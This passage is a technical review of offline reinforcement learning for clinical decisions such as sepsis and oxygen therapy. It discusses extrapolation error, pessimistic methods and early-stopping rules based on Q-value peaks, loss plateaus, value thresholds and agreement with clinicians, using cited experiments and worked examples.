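Kumar and colleagues tested whether more data would help by training a standard algorithm on recordings of an expert controller for a simulated running robot. The resulting policies had negative returns, but the algorithm estimated their values as large and positive. Increasing the number of samples did not fix this, although it resembled ordinary overfitting. The problem was much smaller with data from a random controller, which tries every action. The expert's recordings did not include the mistakes an expert avoids, so the algorithm had no evidence that those actions were bad. Doctors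 who follow a consistent practice leave similar gaps in their records.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of an algorithm at the same time on the same records of a simulated hopping robot, but only one copy chose the robot's actions. The other copy did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. The robot's actions were continuous, unlike the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis example, but the problem also occurs with a short list of actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that on Atari games, existing algorithms trained on data from a single policy did worse than that policy.

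### Errors in the evaluator and in the records

Overfitting to the evaluator happens during or after training, when researchers score many checkpoints by off-policy evaluation and keep the one with the highest score. Each score contains some error, so the selected checkpoint's score is likely to be too high.

A policy can also learn a bias in the records, which, unlike random error, isn't due to chance. Suppose doctors give a drug to patients who look worse in ways the database doesn't capture. Patients on the drug will then die more often than others who appear similar in the records, and the policy will learn to avoid the drug even if it helps. Adding more patients from the same hospitals would make the estimate of the drug's effect more precise without removing the bias.

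| Error | Does it grow with training time? | Does it show on held-out patients? | Does it shrink with more data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Yes in a flexible model; in a table it settles as the values converge | Yes, if enough of them received the rare treatment | Yes |
| Extrapolation error | Often, because inflated values enter the targets | Rarely, because they did not receive the missing treatment either | Only if the new patients received the missing treatments |
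| Fitting the evaluator | Yes, if researchers score more checkpoints as training goes on | Not on the patients used to choose; fresh patients can reveal it | Yes, as far as chance caused the errors in the scores |
| Bias in the records | Only until the policy has learned it | No, if they come from the same source | No |

### One step of improvement against many

If repeated maximisation does harm, an algorithm that improves the policy only once should sometimes beat one that keeps going. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested this with a simple method:

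1. Estimate the Q-values of the behaviour policy. The target for each transition uses the treatment that the patient actually received next, instead of the one with the highest value.
2. Change the policy once, towards treatments with higher Q-values, while keeping it close to the behaviour policy.
3. Stop.

One step of policy improvement takes more than one iteration of fitted Q iteration, because the first stage needs enough regressions to carry a patient's outcome back to the earliest decision. The resulting policy therefore takes later outcomes into account, but it is limited by the assumption that doctors will continue to treat the patient as they did before.

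In the toy example of shock and stable patients, half of the recorded patients in each state received fluids and half a vasopressor. Under that behaviour policy, the value in shock is 0.213 for the vasopressor and 0.200 for fluids, so one step of policy improvement chooses the vasopressor by a small margin. Training to full convergence raises the vasopressor's value to 0.43, because it assumes that patients who become stable will then get the best treatment in the records. One step relies less on estimates of later treatments, but it also gives less credit for real improvements in later care.

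Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared three versions of the same algorithm on simulated robots. The multi-step version repeated the evaluation and improvement stages, training each to convergence. The iterative version switched between these stages after every small update, as most offline algorithms do. Higher scores are better.

| Robot and source of data | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
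| Hopper, moderately good policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker, moderately good policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Half-cheetah, moderately good policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Half-cheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

The iterative version's performance often improved at first and then collapsed. To explain this, they treat the error at each step as an extra reward, so that an estimated Q-value equals the true Q-value plus the discounted sum of the errors the policy will encounter later. Training on these estimates therefore optimises the policy for overestimates as well as real rewards, and each new round on the same data allows it to exploit more of the overestimates.

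They illustrated this on a small grid with one good state and many bad ones. The bad states had noisy rewards that averaged −0.5, so in a finite data set a few of them looked good by chance. The first improved policy performed best, and later policies moved towards these overrated states. Repeated improvement amplified sampling noise even though the example had no neural network and no missing treatments.

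A further experiment separated the effect of reusing the data from the effect of moving away from them by training new Q-functions, from scratch and on independent data, for checkpoints of the iterative algorithm. The original Q-functions overestimated the policies' values. The new ones did not have the same bias, but they also became less accurate as the policies moved away from the behaviour policy. Evaluating a policy on independent patients can therefore remove much of the optimism, but it can't make up for the lack of data on treatments that clinicians rarely gave.

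Several steps did better than one on the random half-cheetah data, where broad coverage kept the errors small and the behaviour policy was so poor that its own Q-values were a weak guide to better actions. One step did better once Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed in a surprisingly small number of recordings from the moderately good policy. Clinical records look more like the mixture, since doctors are usually competent and avoid many treatments. One step is therefore a sensible first comparison for a clinical study, though the researchers tuned their settings in the simulator, which a hospital can't do.

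Iteration does less harm if the targets use only recorded treatments. According to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), implicit Q-learning takes several improvement steps without using value estimates for actions outside the data. This removes the main source of extrapolation error, but the algorithm can still favour a recorded treatment because four patients who received it happened to do well.

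More recent work suggests that the size of each step matters as well as the number of steps. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) modified TD3+BC, an algorithm that maximises estimated value while penalising distance from the recorded actions. They replaced its single policy with a chain of up to four. The first policy stays close to the data, each later one stays close to the one before it, and only the last is used. With a moderate total step size, the average score over nine simulated tasks was 79.9 for four policies and 41.9 for one. With small totals the scores were similar (69.1 and 66.6), and with the largest totals even the chain of four averaged only 41.4.

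This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the value estimates in both versions of TD3+BC kept changing for a million updates. "One step" here means a single policy inside an iterative algorithm. Only the first policy in the chain supplied actions for the targets, and it stayed closer to the recorded actions than the policy of ordinary TD3+BC did. This fits the idea that the damage comes through the targets, although Choi and colleagues did not show that the value estimates became more accurate. In another test using value estimates from implicit Q-learning and expert data for two robots, performance collapsed with longer chains but stayed high with a single policy.

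### When validation error turns upward

In offline reinforcement learning, as in supervised learning, validation error can rise late in training. This is clearest when the quantity being learned stays fixed.

The Q-values of the behaviour policy are fixed in this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators* to choose how long to train a one-step method. They trained a reference Q-function on all the data for 2 million updates, trained a second on 95 per cent of the data, and measured the gap between the two on the remaining 5 per cent. The gap generally widened again when training went on too long. They chose lengths from 200,000 to 1.5 million updates, with both extremes coming from the same simulated robot on different data sets. An update count copied from another study may therefore be far from right.

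The reference Q-function was a network whose training had used the validation data, so the curves measure agreement with that network, not with true outcomes. The method also stops working once the algorithm improves the policy repeatedly, because there is no longer a single set of Q-values to learn.

Shrinking the data set can have the same effect as training for longer. In *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob, Islam and Precup (2021) trained several algorithms on data sets of 5,000 to 1 million recorded steps from expert controllers. With small data sets, the policies' actions kept getting closer to the expert's on the training data while moving further away on held-out data. TD3+BC was usually the best algorithm with a million steps and the worst with 5,000. The sepsis cohort of Komorowski and colleagues falls between these sizes,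 with at most about 300,000 steps.

This validation error measures how closely a policy copies an expert. Arnob and colleagues also tested an imitation algorithm that could practise in the simulator, and it performed better than the offline algorithms despite a worse validation error. A policy meant to improve on clinicians has to differ from them somewhere, so moving further from their choices doesn't by itself show that the policy has got worse.

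In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied overfitting on small problems with known true values. A moderate number of updates per sample worked best, while too many led to fast early learning followed by overfitting. When they used the true values to pick the best stopping point within each iteration of fitted Q iteration, which no real study could do, performance improved only modestly. Large networks did better than small ones despite overfitting, because small networks could not represent the Q-values well enough. These programs continued to collect new data, so the gain from ideal stopping might be different with fixed records.

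Later work changed the explanation of some of these curves. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) measured the temporal-difference error on held-out transitions while simulated robots learned by trial and error. In small networks, using more transitions per update lowered the training error but raised the validation error. If memorisation were the cause, larger networks should have had higher validation errors, but their errors were lower on both sets.

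Fu, Rybkin and colleagues trained a second network only to predict the first network's targets. When the targets came from a small network, the second network had a high validation error regardless of its own size. They attribute this error to poor targets and call the effect *TD-overfitting*. If the same holds for retrospective data, a rising validation error could mean that the network is too small, and shrinking it, the usual response, would make the problem worse.

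The cart-and-pole experiments also show that policies can get worse even when the data are sufficient to train a good one. In all five runs in which the program learned by trial and error, Lange and colleagues saw the policies get worse after about 200 attempts, and more data and updates did not restore them within 500 attempts. But a new network trained only on the records of all 500 attempts in one run produced a policy that balanced the pole at least as steadily as the best earlier ones.

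### What pessimism limits and what it leaves

Some methods address extrapolation error directly by limiting the policy to treatments that the data support, while *pessimistic* methods do so by lowering the estimated value of treatments with little support. If only recorded treatments can enter a target, its values come from parts of the model fitted to recorded transitions, so an inflated estimate for an unseen treatment can't spread to earlier decisions.

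The limit can be strict or loose. The method of Fujimoto and colleagues generates actions similar to those in the data and chooses among them. Kumar and colleagues found this too strict for data from a poor or random policy, and proposed allowing any action that the behaviour policy takes with a probability above some minimum. Under their rule, a treatment that 10 per cent of similar patients received could become the recommendation for all of them. Lowering the minimum admits more good policies but also more value estimates based on little data. Their bound on the loss has a separate term for each effect.

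Conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method, lowers the values directly and doesn't require an estimate of the behaviour policy. Its original paper, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), notes that penalties based on uncertainty had generally performed poorly because they need very accurate uncertainty estimates. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses uncertainty. It again traces overestimation to errors that accumulate through the targets, and proposes using actions with lower uncertainty in those targets.

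These methods still require deciding when to stop. Kumar and colleagues reported that their policies sometimes got worse in long runs, and suggested an early stopping condition as future work.

A limit on the policy also does not remove sampling noise. Suppose 4 of 400 patients in a state received a rare treatment and all four survived. A minimum probability of 0.5 per cent would still allow the treatment, and the algorithm can wrongly favour it because of those four patients. A penalty based on the number of patients works better here, because the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence limit on survival is 47 per cent, far below the common treatment's 85 per cent. But the same penalty would also reject a rare treatment with a true survival rate of 95 per cent.

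Pessimism does not protect against a bias that affects common treatments, because the penalty is small for any treatment with thousands of records, even if those records are misleading. It can also worsen overfitting to the evaluator, because the strength of the penalty has to be chosen, and trying six strengths at every checkpoint produces six times as many candidates to score.

Another problem is that uneven records make the pessimism penalty uneven too. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) studied how this affects performance in situations absent from training. They trained networks on a simulated arm in four positions, each a quarter-turn from the next, and tested them at other angles. Performance stayed close to optimal when the penalty was the same in all four positions, even at ten times the maximum return. But if the penalty differed between positions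 in a way that broke the symmetry, performance fell as the penalty grew. They also proved that idealised networks can generalise worse with a mild but uneven penalty than with a severe but even one.

In medicine, a drug might work equally well in younger and older patients, but doctors might have given it mostly to younger ones. A pessimistic method would lower its estimate of the drug's benefit for older patients only, and might recommend another treatment for them even though no recorded outcome favours it. Weltevrede and colleagues reduced the problem by training the policy to act consistently across rotated versions of the same situation. A hospital could do the same across age groups only if it already knew that the drug worked equally well in both.

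## Stopping rules based on value curves, stability and agreement with clinicians

The stopping rules that require the least extra work use only numbers that a training run already produces, such as average Q-values, losses, or the distance between the policy's recommendations and the doctors' choices. Researchers can end training when one of these numbers peaks, levels off, or crosses a threshold.

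### The peak of the average Q-value

Pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of treatments with little support in the data, and this affects the average Q-value as training goes on. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, used the effect to choose checkpoints in conservative Q-learning. That algorithm trains a Q-network to minimise

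$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

*D* is the set of records, *y* is the usual target, and μ is a rule that gives most weight to the treatments with the highest current Q-values. The squared term is the ordinary training loss. The term in large brackets is a penalty, with strength set by α, that lowers the values of treatments that currently look best and raises the values of treatments that doctors gave.

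If the Q-values are in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the solution for each cell:

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Here *y*(*s*,*a*) is the average target in the cell, and π_β(*a*|*s*) is the share of recorded patients in state *s* who received treatment *a*. Suppose doctors gave fluids to 90 per cent of patients in shock and a vasopressor to 10 per cent. If the vasopressor has the higher Q-value and μ puts all its weight on it, the penalty lowers the vasopressor's value by α(1/0.1 − 1) = 9α and raises the value of fluids by α. If fluids had the higher Q-value and μ put all its weight on them, the penalty would lower their value by only 0.11α.

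The two changes cancel when averaged over the treatments that doctors gave, since 0.1 × 9α equals 0.9 × α. The penalty therefore affects the average Q-value of recorded treatments only through the targets. Early in training the average rises, because the Q-values start near zero and information about successful outcomes spreads back to earlier steps in the records. Once the policy prefers rarely recorded treatments, their lowered values enter the targets for earlier steps, and the average can start to fall. The rare treatments also stop having higher Q-values than the common ones, so the policy drifts back towards the behaviour policy.

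Kumar and colleagues proved part of this for the tabular case. The average cannot fall while it is below the average return in the records, so a fall implies that the algorithm had estimated a higher value for its own policy than for the recorded behaviour. They treat the later decline as overfitting and recommend the following procedure.

1. Save checkpoints at regular intervals. At each one, record the average Q-value over the recorded states and treatments, the TD error, and the penalty.
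2. Check that the TD error is small and the penalty is clearly negative. If either is too large, the run is underfitting, and it needs a larger network or a different α.
3. If the average Q-value rises and then falls, keep the checkpoint at the peak. If the algorithm updates the policy more slowly than the Q-values, keep the next checkpoint after the peak.
4. If the average rises and levels off, keep any checkpoint from the level stretch.

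Training has to continue past the peak for anyone to see it, so the procedure mainly selects a checkpoint and saves little computing time.

#### The robot tests

In the main real-world test, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it on a tray. The training data were 200 attempts by a scripted controller that succeeded 35 per cent of the time. The average Q-value rose and then fell, and the rule selected epoch 50, the first checkpoint after the peak. Kumar and colleagues then tested several checkpoints on the robot, with nine attempts each. They also trained a version with an information bottleneck, which regularises the Q-network by limiting how much detail about the state it can use.

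| Successful attempts | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| With the information bottleneck | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The selected checkpoint did best in the original run, but the comparison is rough because there were so few attempts. Two equally good policies would show a gap as large as 7 successes to 4 about one time in three by chance. The steady decline to 2 successes in 9 attempts is more convincing than any single comparison.

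Regularisation made the Q-values level off instead of falling, and the later checkpoints stayed good. According to the discussion, all four regularised checkpoints succeeded 7 or 8 times, but the result listed for epoch 50 is 3 of 9. If the lower figure is right, the regularised run took longer to produce a good policy, and stopping it at the epoch that suited the original run would have been a mistake.

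Two tasks on another robot, putting a lid on a pot and opening a drawer, show why the check for underfitting comes first. The original policy failed all 12 attempts at each task. The average Q-value had not fallen, so there was no peak for the peak rule to use. But the TD error was large, so Kumar and colleagues trained a larger policy network, which succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer.

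In simulation, the rule picked checkpoints close to the best of each run when the data contained only 50 or 100 attempts. It also worked reasonably well for values of α from 0.1 to 10. With α at 0.01 or below, the penalty was too weak to prevent overestimation, the average did not fall, and the policies were poor. A clear peak can also appear in a run that contains no good policy. With α at 50, the average rose and fell as usual, but every checkpoint was poor because the policy did little more than imitate the data.

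#### Applying the rule to patient records

Kumar and colleagues designed the peak rule for conservative methods, in which the penalty for leaving the data carries over into the values of earlier steps. The rule also worked with one other such method after they adjusted the quantity being averaged. They did not design it for methods that only restrict the choice of treatment in the current state, which they say include batch-constrained Q-learning. Killian and colleagues, and later Gao, used versions of that algorithm for sepsis, so the peak rule does not apply to their policies.

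Researchers who use conservative Q-learning have to choose α to suit their own reward scale. In the robot experiments, rewards were 0 or 1 and α was 1. In the table example above, an α of 1 would lower the vasopressor's value by 9. That penalty would exceed the whole range of possible values if rewards were +1 for survival and −1 for death, but it would be less than 5 per cent of the range with the rewards of +100 and −100 that Komorowski and colleagues used.

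The check for underfitting also works less well on patient data. Kumar and colleagues estimate the total error in the Q-values by multiplying the TD error by the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and compare the result with the range of possible values. Suppose all patients have a 9 per cent risk of death and nothing in their records shows who will die. The correct value just before the outcome is then 0.82, and the outcome differs from it by 0.33 on average. Averaged over an eighteen-step stay, this gives a TD error of about 0.018 per step. Multiplying by 100, the horizon for a γ of 0.99, gives an estimated error of 1.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, although every Q-value is correct. A comparison with a larger network, which Kumar and colleagues also recommend, is more useful here, because a larger network cannot remove randomness in the outcomes.

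The proof about rising and falling averages assumes rewards of 0 or 1. With a reward of −1 for death, the average could fall from the start in a patient group with high mortality, as value estimates for earlier points in the records began to reflect later deaths. That would be normal learning, and stopping at the highest average would yield an almost untrained policy.

More fundamentally, the curve consists of the algorithm's estimates on its own training data. It can show that the penalty has begun to dominate, but a treatment that looks good because of a bias in the records raises the average just as a good treatment does. Kumar and colleagues describe their guidelines as heuristic and their validation as largely empirical.

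### Gao's plateau rule for a sepsis model

A plateau rule ends training when a monitored number stops changing. Gao devised a detailed one for the encoder, the network that summarises each sepsis patient's history. The encoder is a neural controlled differential equation, a type of network that updates its summary continuously, so it can handle measurements taken at irregular times.

Gao trained the encoder to predict the next measurements while keeping its summaries correlated with three standard scores of illness severity. The total loss *L* is the prediction error minus the sum of the three correlations. Training stops at the first epoch *e* that meets all of these conditions:

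1. The validation loss is close to its lowest value so far:

$$L_{\text{val}}(e)\;\le\;\min_{j\le e}L_{\text{val}}(j)+0.1$$

2. The total loss has varied by no more than 2 per cent of its minimum over the last 30 epochs:

$$\max_{e-30\le i\le e}L(i)-\min_{e-30\le i\le e}L(i)\;\le\;0.02\,\min_{e-30\le i\le e}L(i)$$

3. The average correlation with the severity scores on the training patients is at least 0.7.

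For example, if the lowest total loss in the last 30 epochs was 0.500, training can stop only if the highest was at most 0.510. A run that swings between 0.500 and 0.520 has to continue, even if its validation loss is the best so far.

The plateau formula fails when the total loss is negative, which can happen because the loss subtracts three correlations. The right-hand side is then negative too, so the condition cannot be met, however small the variation. Measuring the variation against a fixed scale would avoid this.

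#### Overfitting and numerical instability

The plateau condition is there because this kind of encoder can become numerically unstable. This happens when the differential equation solver can no longer follow the rapid changes that the network has learned. The training loss then rises along with the validation loss, whereas in overfitting only the validation loss rises.

A standard patience rule on the validation loss would stop training whether the problem is overfitting or instability, but the remedies differ. More patients or a simpler network can reduce overfitting, while instability may call for a different equation solver. Recording both the training and validation losses is enough to distinguish the two problems and takes no extra effort.

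Gao compared an encoder that met all the conditions with one from later in training, when the losses had become unstable. Policies trained on each encoder were evaluated on the validation patients with weighted importance sampling, which reweights recorded patients to estimate a new policy's results. The estimated value reached 0.9195 with the stable encoder and 0.00000032 with the unstable one. With rewards of +1 and −1, the first figure corresponds to about 96 per cent survival, compared with 91 per cent among the recorded patients.

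Gao describes the second figure as a complete failure of value estimation. For a number so close to zero, this is more plausible than the literal reading, which is that half the patients die. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a badly overtrained encoder ruins the later steps of the analysis, but it is little help in estimating how many patients would survive under either policy.

The rule was also compared with a checkpoint chosen because it was unstable. A simpler rule, such as keeping the encoder with the lowest validation loss, might have avoided that checkpoint too.

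#### What the plateau leaves open

Gao's rule covers only when to stop training the encoder, so a hospital using it would still need a way to decide when to stop training the policy.

To set the four thresholds, Gao tried four values for each, which gives 256 versions of the stopping rule. With different network sizes, learning rates and weights for the severity scores, the full grid has 18,432 combinations. Gao kept the combination with the highest average policy score, and the 0.92 is the same kind of score on the validation patients. The thresholds of 0.1, 30 epochs, 0.02 and 0.7 therefore suited this score in this data set, and another hospital would have little reason to copy them.

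Gao also tested whether a steadier training curve leads to a better policy by adding three techniques for stabilising the encoder, one at a time. Gradient clipping limits the size of each update, an implicit solver handles rapid changes more reliably, and a stiffness penalty makes the network less likely to learn such changes.

| Technique | Length of plateau (epochs) | Average change per epoch on the plateau | Policy's estimated value |
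|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 0.0028 | 0.9195 |
| Gradient clipping | 45.8 | 0.0031 | 0.6547 |
| Implicit solver | 46.5 | 0.0027 | 0.9206 |
| Stiffness penalty | 43.0 | 0.0030 | 0.9189 |

Gradient clipping produced a longer plateau than using no technique, but a much worse score. Its plateau was almost exactly as flat as the one with the stiffness penalty, which did not noticeably lower the score. Gao concludes that clipping may suppress changes in the patient's condition that the encoder needs to represent. Stability was therefore necessary in these experiments, but it did not distinguish good encoders from mediocre ones.

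The condition on severity scores requires the summaries to reflect how ill the patients are, which a loss curve doesn't measure. Within each validation patient's record, the summaries' correlation with the scores averaged about 0.45 for the stable encoder and about zero for the unstable one. An encoder that fails this test has lost information that any doctor would consider relevant, though passing doesn't rule out that it may omit the details that determine which treatment works.

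### Thresholds on the estimated value

Instead of waiting for a plateau, researchers can stop as soon as the new policy looks clearly better or clearly worse than the old one. Ma, Yang and Szabó (2024), in *To Switch or Not to Switch?*, use such a rule for organisations that have followed one policy for a long time and must decide whether replacing it is worth the cost. They subtract the cost of switching from the new policy's estimated value and call the result its net value. The rule works as follows:

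1. Estimate the value of the old policy from the records.
2. Train the new policy for at least 20 epochs of 1,000 updates each, and estimate its net value in every epoch.
3. Stop if the net value has exceeded the old policy's value by a set margin in two consecutive epochs.
4. Stop as well if it has been below the old policy's value by a set margin in two consecutive epochs.
5. Otherwise continue until a maximum number of epochs, which was 100 for the simulated robots.

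Ma and colleagues introduced the rule because long training on data from a weak policy might stop helping or make the estimates diverge. Stopping on bad results saves computing time, but stopping on good results is riskier because the estimate comes from the same Q-networks being trained. A sudden rise in estimated value could mean that the policy has improved or that the Q-values have begun to diverge, and the rule would end training in either case. Ma and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the lower of two networks' estimates and limiting the size of updates.

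They tested their whole method in simulators, ten runs at a time, and checked each final decision by running both policies. When the old policy was poor, the decision to switch or stay was right in 90 per cent of runs for a simulated ant, 70 per cent for a half-cheetah and 100 per cent for a hopper. When the old policy was already good, the figures were 100, 100 and 80 per cent. In a traffic-light simulation, all decisions were right. These results cover the training method, the final comparison and the stopping rule together, so they don't show how much the rule contributed.

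The margins would need rethinking for patients. One version of the rule requires the new policy's net value to exceed a positive old value by a fixed percentage, 15 per cent for the half-cheetah and 100 per cent for the other two robots. In a sepsis cohort with 9 per cent mortality, the clinicians' policy has a value of about 0.82. Raising that by 15 per cent would give 0.94, or 97 per cent survival, and raising it by 100 per cent would give 1.64, which is impossible when the highest value is 1. Doctors could more easily judge a margin in percentage points of survival.

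### Counting changed recommendations

Policy iteration stops when no recommendation changes. A looser version for other algorithms would stop when few recommendations change between one check and the next. If π_k is the policy at check *k* and the records contain *N* patient steps, the share of changed recommendations is

$$c_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\pi_k(s_i)\neq\pi_{k-1}(s_i)\}$$

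Training might end when this share stays below 1 per cent for five checks in a row. Counting patient steps instead of states prevents hundreds of rare states from dominating the result.

This number has an advantage over the average Q-value because it reflects what the policy would do. Q-values can keep rising by the same amount for every treatment without changing any recommendation. But the number can mislead, because recommendations can stay the same before any outcome has affected the values at earlier steps. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of iterations, at least eighteen in the sepsis example.

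The rule can also miss slow drift. If 0.5 per cent of recommendations change at every check, the share never exceeds the limit, but up to half of all recommendations could be different after 100 checks. Comparing each policy with the one from 20 checks earlier, as well as with the previous one, would detect this drift.

The opposite problem arises when two treatments have nearly equal Q-values, such as 0.700 and 0.701. Small updates can then reverse their order repeatedly, so training continues even though the choice hardly matters.

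Online reinforcement learning uses a similar count to measure the cost of changing a policy. Ma and colleagues criticise it for treating every change as equally large. In the sepsis example, a move from one fluid dose to the next would count as much as a move from no vasopressor to the highest dose. They instead group the possible actions and measure how much probability moves between groups. If the old policy gives a vasopressor to 20 per cent of patients in some state and the new policy gives it to 50 per cent, the change between the groups "vasopressor" and "no vasopressor" is 0.3, regardless of how the doses shift within each group. They propose this measure as a cost, but it would also suit a stopping rule, since doctors care more about starting a drug than about adjusting it slightly.

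### A harmful policy that passes a plateau test

Suppose 1,000 patients with low blood pressure look alike in the records, but 350 are severely ill. Doctors can see this at the bedside, but the database does not record it. A drug raises survival from 50 to 70 per cent in the severely ill patients and from 90 to 95 per cent in the others. Doctors give it to 300 of the severely ill patients and 100 of the others.

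| Group | Received the drug | Survived | Did not receive it | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 300 | 210 | 50 | 25 |
| Less ill | 100 | 95 | 550 | 495 |
| All, as the records show them | 400 | 305 (76%) | 600 | 520 (87%) |

The drug helps both groups, but in the records survival is lower among the patients who received it. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average recorded reward is 0.525 with the drug and 0.733 without it.

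Now suppose an algorithm starts with both Q-values at zero, and they move half of the remaining distance to these averages before each check. Training ends when the policy's estimated value has varied by no more than 2 per cent of its minimum over four checks and the recommendation has not changed.

| Check | Q-value without the drug | Q-value with the drug | Variation over the last four checks | Actual value of the policy |
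|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.492 | 87.5% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.710 | 0.509 | 29.2% | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.722 | 0.517 | 12.5% | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.728 | 0.521 | 5.8% | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.730 | 0.523 | 2.8% | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.732 | 0.524 | 1.4% | 0.52 |

The test passes at the ninth check. The policy withholds the drug from everyone and has an estimated value of 0.73, equivalent to 87 per cent survival. If a hospital followed it, 175 of the 350 severely ill patients and 585 of the 650 others would survive, or 76 per cent overall. Survival was 82.5 per cent under the doctors and would be 86 per cent if everyone received the drug.

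The problem is not visible during training. The recommendation is the same at every check, the two Q-values are well apart, and both approach the recorded averages smoothly. Requiring a longer plateau or a stricter tolerance would delay the stop without changing the policy. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospital would not reveal it either.

### Agreement with clinicians

Researchers may want to stop training before a policy's recommendations move too far from standard care. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this stopping rule in *Reinforcement Learning Assisted Oxygen Therapy for COVID-19 Patients Under Intensive Care*. They trained a policy on the records of 1,372 patients from a New York hospital group to set oxygen flow at any rate from 0 to 60 litres per minute. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death.

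Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, trains two networks together. One estimates Q-values, and the other proposes the oxygen flow that maximises them. During training, Zheng and colleagues monitored the TD error and the average squared difference between the policy's flow rates and the physicians':

$$D_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\pi_k(s_i)-a_i\big)^2$$

Here *a*_i is the flow that the physician chose at step *i*. They found that this difference tended to settle later than the TD error, so a rule based on the TD error alone would have stopped training while the recommendations were still changing. They stopped once the difference had not improved for 500 iterations. This is ordinary early stopping with a patience of 500, using the physicians' decisions in place of correct answers.

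The signal is attractive because it uses recorded decisions, which are available for every patient step, and concerns the recommendations themselves. It is also the only part of the training procedure that favours staying close to standard care, since the algorithm doesn't penalise leaving the data. However, nothing in the training objective makes the difference shrink, so when it stops shrinking depends on how the Q-values happen to develop. Zheng and colleagues don't specify whether they measured the difference on the training patients or on others.

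Although training was stopped based on agreement with physicians, the final policy still differed considerably from what they did. Its recommendation was within 10 litres per minute of the physician's choice 44 per cent of the time, and within 5 litres 29 per cent of the time.

Zheng and colleagues estimated that the policy would lower seven-day mortality from 7.94 to 5.37 per cent, but this figure is weak evidence for the stopping rule. It comes from a survival model in which each additional litre of oxygen per minute raises the predicted risk of death by about 1 per cent. Sicker patients need more oxygen, so the model may predict fewer deaths under a policy merely because the policy recommends less oxygen. The study also did not compare the rule with any other way of stopping.

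#### Imitation loss in Diffusion-QL

Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use agreement differently. In their algorithm, Diffusion-QL, the policy starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into an action. The training loss for the policy is

$$L(\theta)=L_d(\theta)-\eta'\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

The imitation loss, *L*_d, measures how well the policy reproduces the recorded actions. The other term rewards actions with high Q-values, and η′ sets the balance between the two. The objective therefore includes closeness to the data from the start, unlike in the oxygen study.

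Wang and colleagues save checkpoints during training, stop when the imitation loss rises, and keep the checkpoint with the second or third lowest loss. A low loss means that the policy mostly stays with actions that the data support. They don't choose the lowest loss because that would select the policy that imitates the data most closely, and they want one that improves on the data.

Suppose training stops after five checkpoints, with imitation losses of 0.30, 0.24, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.22. The second lowest loss is at the third checkpoint, before the minimum, and the third lowest is at the fifth, after it. The policies at these two checkpoints may differ a good deal, and the rule includes no criterion for choosing between them. The choice also depends on how often the program saves a checkpoint, because with frequent saving the second lowest loss will usually be almost identical to the lowest.

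Wang and colleagues compared the rule with picking the checkpoint that performed best when tested in the simulator, a test that a hospital cannot run. Higher scores are better.

| Type of task | Chosen by imitation loss | Chosen by trials in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping robots | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| Handling a pen with a robotic hand | 65.1 | 68.3 |
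| Kitchen tasks | 69.0 | 71.6 |

The rule lost little on the running robots, where training was stable and many checkpoints were probably about equally good. It lost the most in the mazes, where training fluctuated more and, as in the sepsis problem, the reward depends only on eventual success. In one maze, the rule's choice scored 66.2 and the simulator's choice 84.0, although both scores varied widely between runs.

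Given these figures, imitation loss is a reasonable stopping signal for Diffusion-QL on simulated tasks. Always choosing the checkpoint with the second-lowest loss gave nearly the same averages, 87.6 for the running robots and 69.1 for the mazes. Wang and colleagues did not report results for the last checkpoint or the one with the lowest loss, so the benefit of avoiding the minimum is unclear.

#### Why more agreement is not always better

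If agreement with clinicians were the only stopping criterion, the highest-scoring policy would be an exact copy of their practice, and there would be no reason to use reinforcement learning.

A policy that matches the doctors' decisions as closely as possible may still lead to worse outcomes than theirs. In the example of the drug for low blood pressure, doctors treated 40 per cent of patients, mainly the sickest. A policy without data on severity can only match the overall rate, by giving the drug to a random 40 per cent. Survival would then be 80.1 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent under the doctors.

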